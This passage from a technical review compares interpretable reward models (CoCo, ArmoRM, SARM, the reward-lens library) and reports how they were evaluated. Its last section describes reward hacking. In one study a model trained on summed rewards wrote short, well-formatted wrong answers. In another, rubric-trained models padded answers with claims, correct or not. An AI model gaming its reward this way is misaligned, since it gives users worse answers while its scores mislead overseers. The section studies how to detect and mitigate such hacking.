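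### How well the descriptions hold up

Wang, Mu and colleagues compare CoCo with their earlier method. *Description match* is the rank correlation between an expert's signal (its weight or contribution contrast) and a language model's judgement of whether new examples fit the description. The last four rows cover each expert's highest-ranking examples. All figures except the description match are percentages or percentage points.

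| | Reddit, earlier method | Reddit, CoCo | 700K, earlier method | 700K, CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward model | 70.4 | 68.6 | 84.4 | 83.6 |
| Description match | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Expert and full model prefer the same answer | 61.6 | 92.9 | 87.9 | 97.4 |
| Removing the expert reverses the preference | 2.2 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Expert prefers the answer people chose | 52.2 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 94.4 |
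| Expert's lead over the other experts' accuracy | 0.1 | 3.2 | 17.8 | 1.7 |

CoCo does better on most measures but lowers accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The two methods differ in both how they train the model and how they select examples, so Wang, Mu and colleagues isolated the effect of selection by choosing examples from one CoCo-trained model in three ways. On Reddit, the expert's preference matched the full model's on 77.9% of the pairs with the largest weights, 85.6% of those with the largest score differences and 93.4% of those with the largest contribution contrasts. Removing the expert reversed 8.3%, 7.5% and 7.9% of the preferences, respectively, so by that measure contribution contrast was no better than the weights.

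The training matters more. Applying the penalties to the weights again, while still selecting examples by contribution contrast, reduced agreement to 64.5% and reversals to 0.2%.

High agreement is weak evidence by itself. Without penalties, the experts learned nearly the same preferences, so each agreed with the full model 99.8% of the time, and removing one almost never changed anything. Removing experts is a better test, but the results depend heavily on the settings. With 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 experts, CoCo's reversal rates on Reddit were 6.6%, 0.1%, 7.9%, 0.5% and 3.1%. The main experiments use 20, the most favourable number. Halving the penalty for unbalanced use reduced the rate to zero.

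The removal test can also miss a large influence. In pair 1, removing safety cuts the first answer's lead from 0.42 to 0.02 but doesn't reverse the preference. Reporting how much of the lead disappears would be more informative than counting reversals.

As in other built-in sums, removing a term tests only the final addition, not whether an expert responds to sardonic humour. Testing that would require making answers more or less sardonic, keeping the rest of the content the same, and checking whether the expert's score changes. The tests don't include this, and with a description match of 0.42, the descriptions could easily be partly wrong.

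Five annotators looked at the top ten examples for five experts per method, and rated CoCo highest for both the coherence of the examples and the quality of the description. With a different frozen reward model, CoCo again had a better description match than the earlier method (0.34 against 0.21), but a lower reversal rate (7.9% against 9.7%). Wang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures are indirect, because nobody knows the true structure of people's preferences.

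### Can one direction stand for the whole model?

In its last step, an ordinary reward model multiplies its internal features by a single list of numbers to get the reward. If we treat this list as a direction in the space of features, we can measure how far each layer moves an answer along it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that does this for several kinds of reward model.

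ArmoRM doesn't fit this scheme, because it has 19 directions and the gate mixes them differently for each prompt. Suppose there are two attributes, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A prompt with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has the combined direction (0.9, 0.1), and a prompt with those weights reversed has (0.1, 0.9). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), matches neither prompt's direction. Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 directions for overall analyses and offers the separate directions for detailed ones, but Nadaf warns that treating any single direction as the model's own would be misleading.

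For a single prompt, however, the reduction can be exact. The weights and the length correction are the same for every answer to that prompt, so one can use those weights to combine the 19 directions into one direction for comparing the answers. This only requires computing a new direction for each prompt.

Nadaf also tested whether replacing the outputs of the layers that add most along the direction has the largest effect. The library replaced each component's output on the better answer with its output on the worse one and recorded the change. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.03 across ArmoRM's 64 components and −0.26 for Skywork, a reward model with a single direction. These averages come from only three answer pairs per model, so the exact values mean little, but they suggest that an exact list of attribute contributions does not show which parts of the network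 produced the attribute scores.

### Fixed weights on many features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe SARM, a reward model that keeps the weights fixed and uses far more concepts. They train a *sparse autoencoder* on the middle layer of a language model and make the reward a weighted sum of its features. A sparse autoencoder has many more features than its input has numbers, but only a few features can be active at once. For a model with 4,096 numbers per layer, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer.

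GPT-4o names the features from texts that activate them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, the rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose and other rewards hardly changed. This supports the feature's name, since changing a feature's weight can only affect answers in which that feature is active.

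On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the larger SARM model scored 73.6 and ArmoRM 66.5. This shows that a reward model can be accurate without prompt-dependent weights, though not that fixed weights are better, since the two models were trained on different data. SARM probably manages without them because it computes its features from the prompt and the answer together. It can have one feature for brevity in mathematics and another for brevity in personal advice, each with its own fixed weight, whereas ArmoRM would have one brevity score and change its weight depending on the prompt.

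The drawback is that the explanation is long and the names of its features are uncertain. In tests by Wang, Mu and colleagues, the description match for SARM's features was only 0.06 on preference-700K and 0.16 on Reddit.

### Do attribute scores reduce reward hacking?

Attribute scores might make a reward harder to exploit, because a language model would have to improve on all of them at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They optimised a small language model against several reward models, on prompts unlike those the reward models had been trained on. They did this with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which generates up to 405 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They then used a larger "gold" reward model to check whether the answers had really improved.

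Adding separately trained attribute scores to an ordinary reward helped in reinforcement learning, where the gold score rose steadily. A rival method that separated only length from quality did not prevent reward hacking in that setting. But in best-of-n selection, adding the attribute scores did worse than using the ordinary reward alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame this on a shortage of good attribute ratings, which made the scores unreliable.

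Their solution is to train the ordinary reward and the attribute scores together on shared features. This worked best in both kinds of optimisation. But the ordinary reward from this joint training did about as well alone as when they averaged it with the attribute scores, so the benefit seems to come from what the shared features learn from the ratings, not from including the attribute scores in the average. These experiments also used plain averages, so they don't show whether a gate like ArmoRM's reduces reward hacking. The gold model is also a reward model and may have its own biases. With a larger reward model, some of the ordinary methods showed no clear hacking either.

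Later work shows that adding up sensible scores can cause reward hacking. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on mathematics with equal weights for correctness, format and length control. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Tracking each score's contribution separately would have revealed this, since format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883.

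Yuan and colleagues raise the weights of scores that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With this method, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights and 55.9% before training. However, format compliance was 70.2%, compared with 94.4% for equal weights. The weights change during training but are the same for every prompt, so these results are stronger evidence against fixed weights than for a gate that sets weights for each prompt.

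Weights chosen for each prompt don't prevent reward hacking either. Many developers now use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge model checks each answer against. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the prompt's criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a language model can raise such a reward while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention, even when a strong judge applies the criteria correctly.

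*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that require an answer to state something, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, correct or not. The criteria's contributions to the score would not have shown the problem, because the rubric put so little weight on what an answer should leave out.
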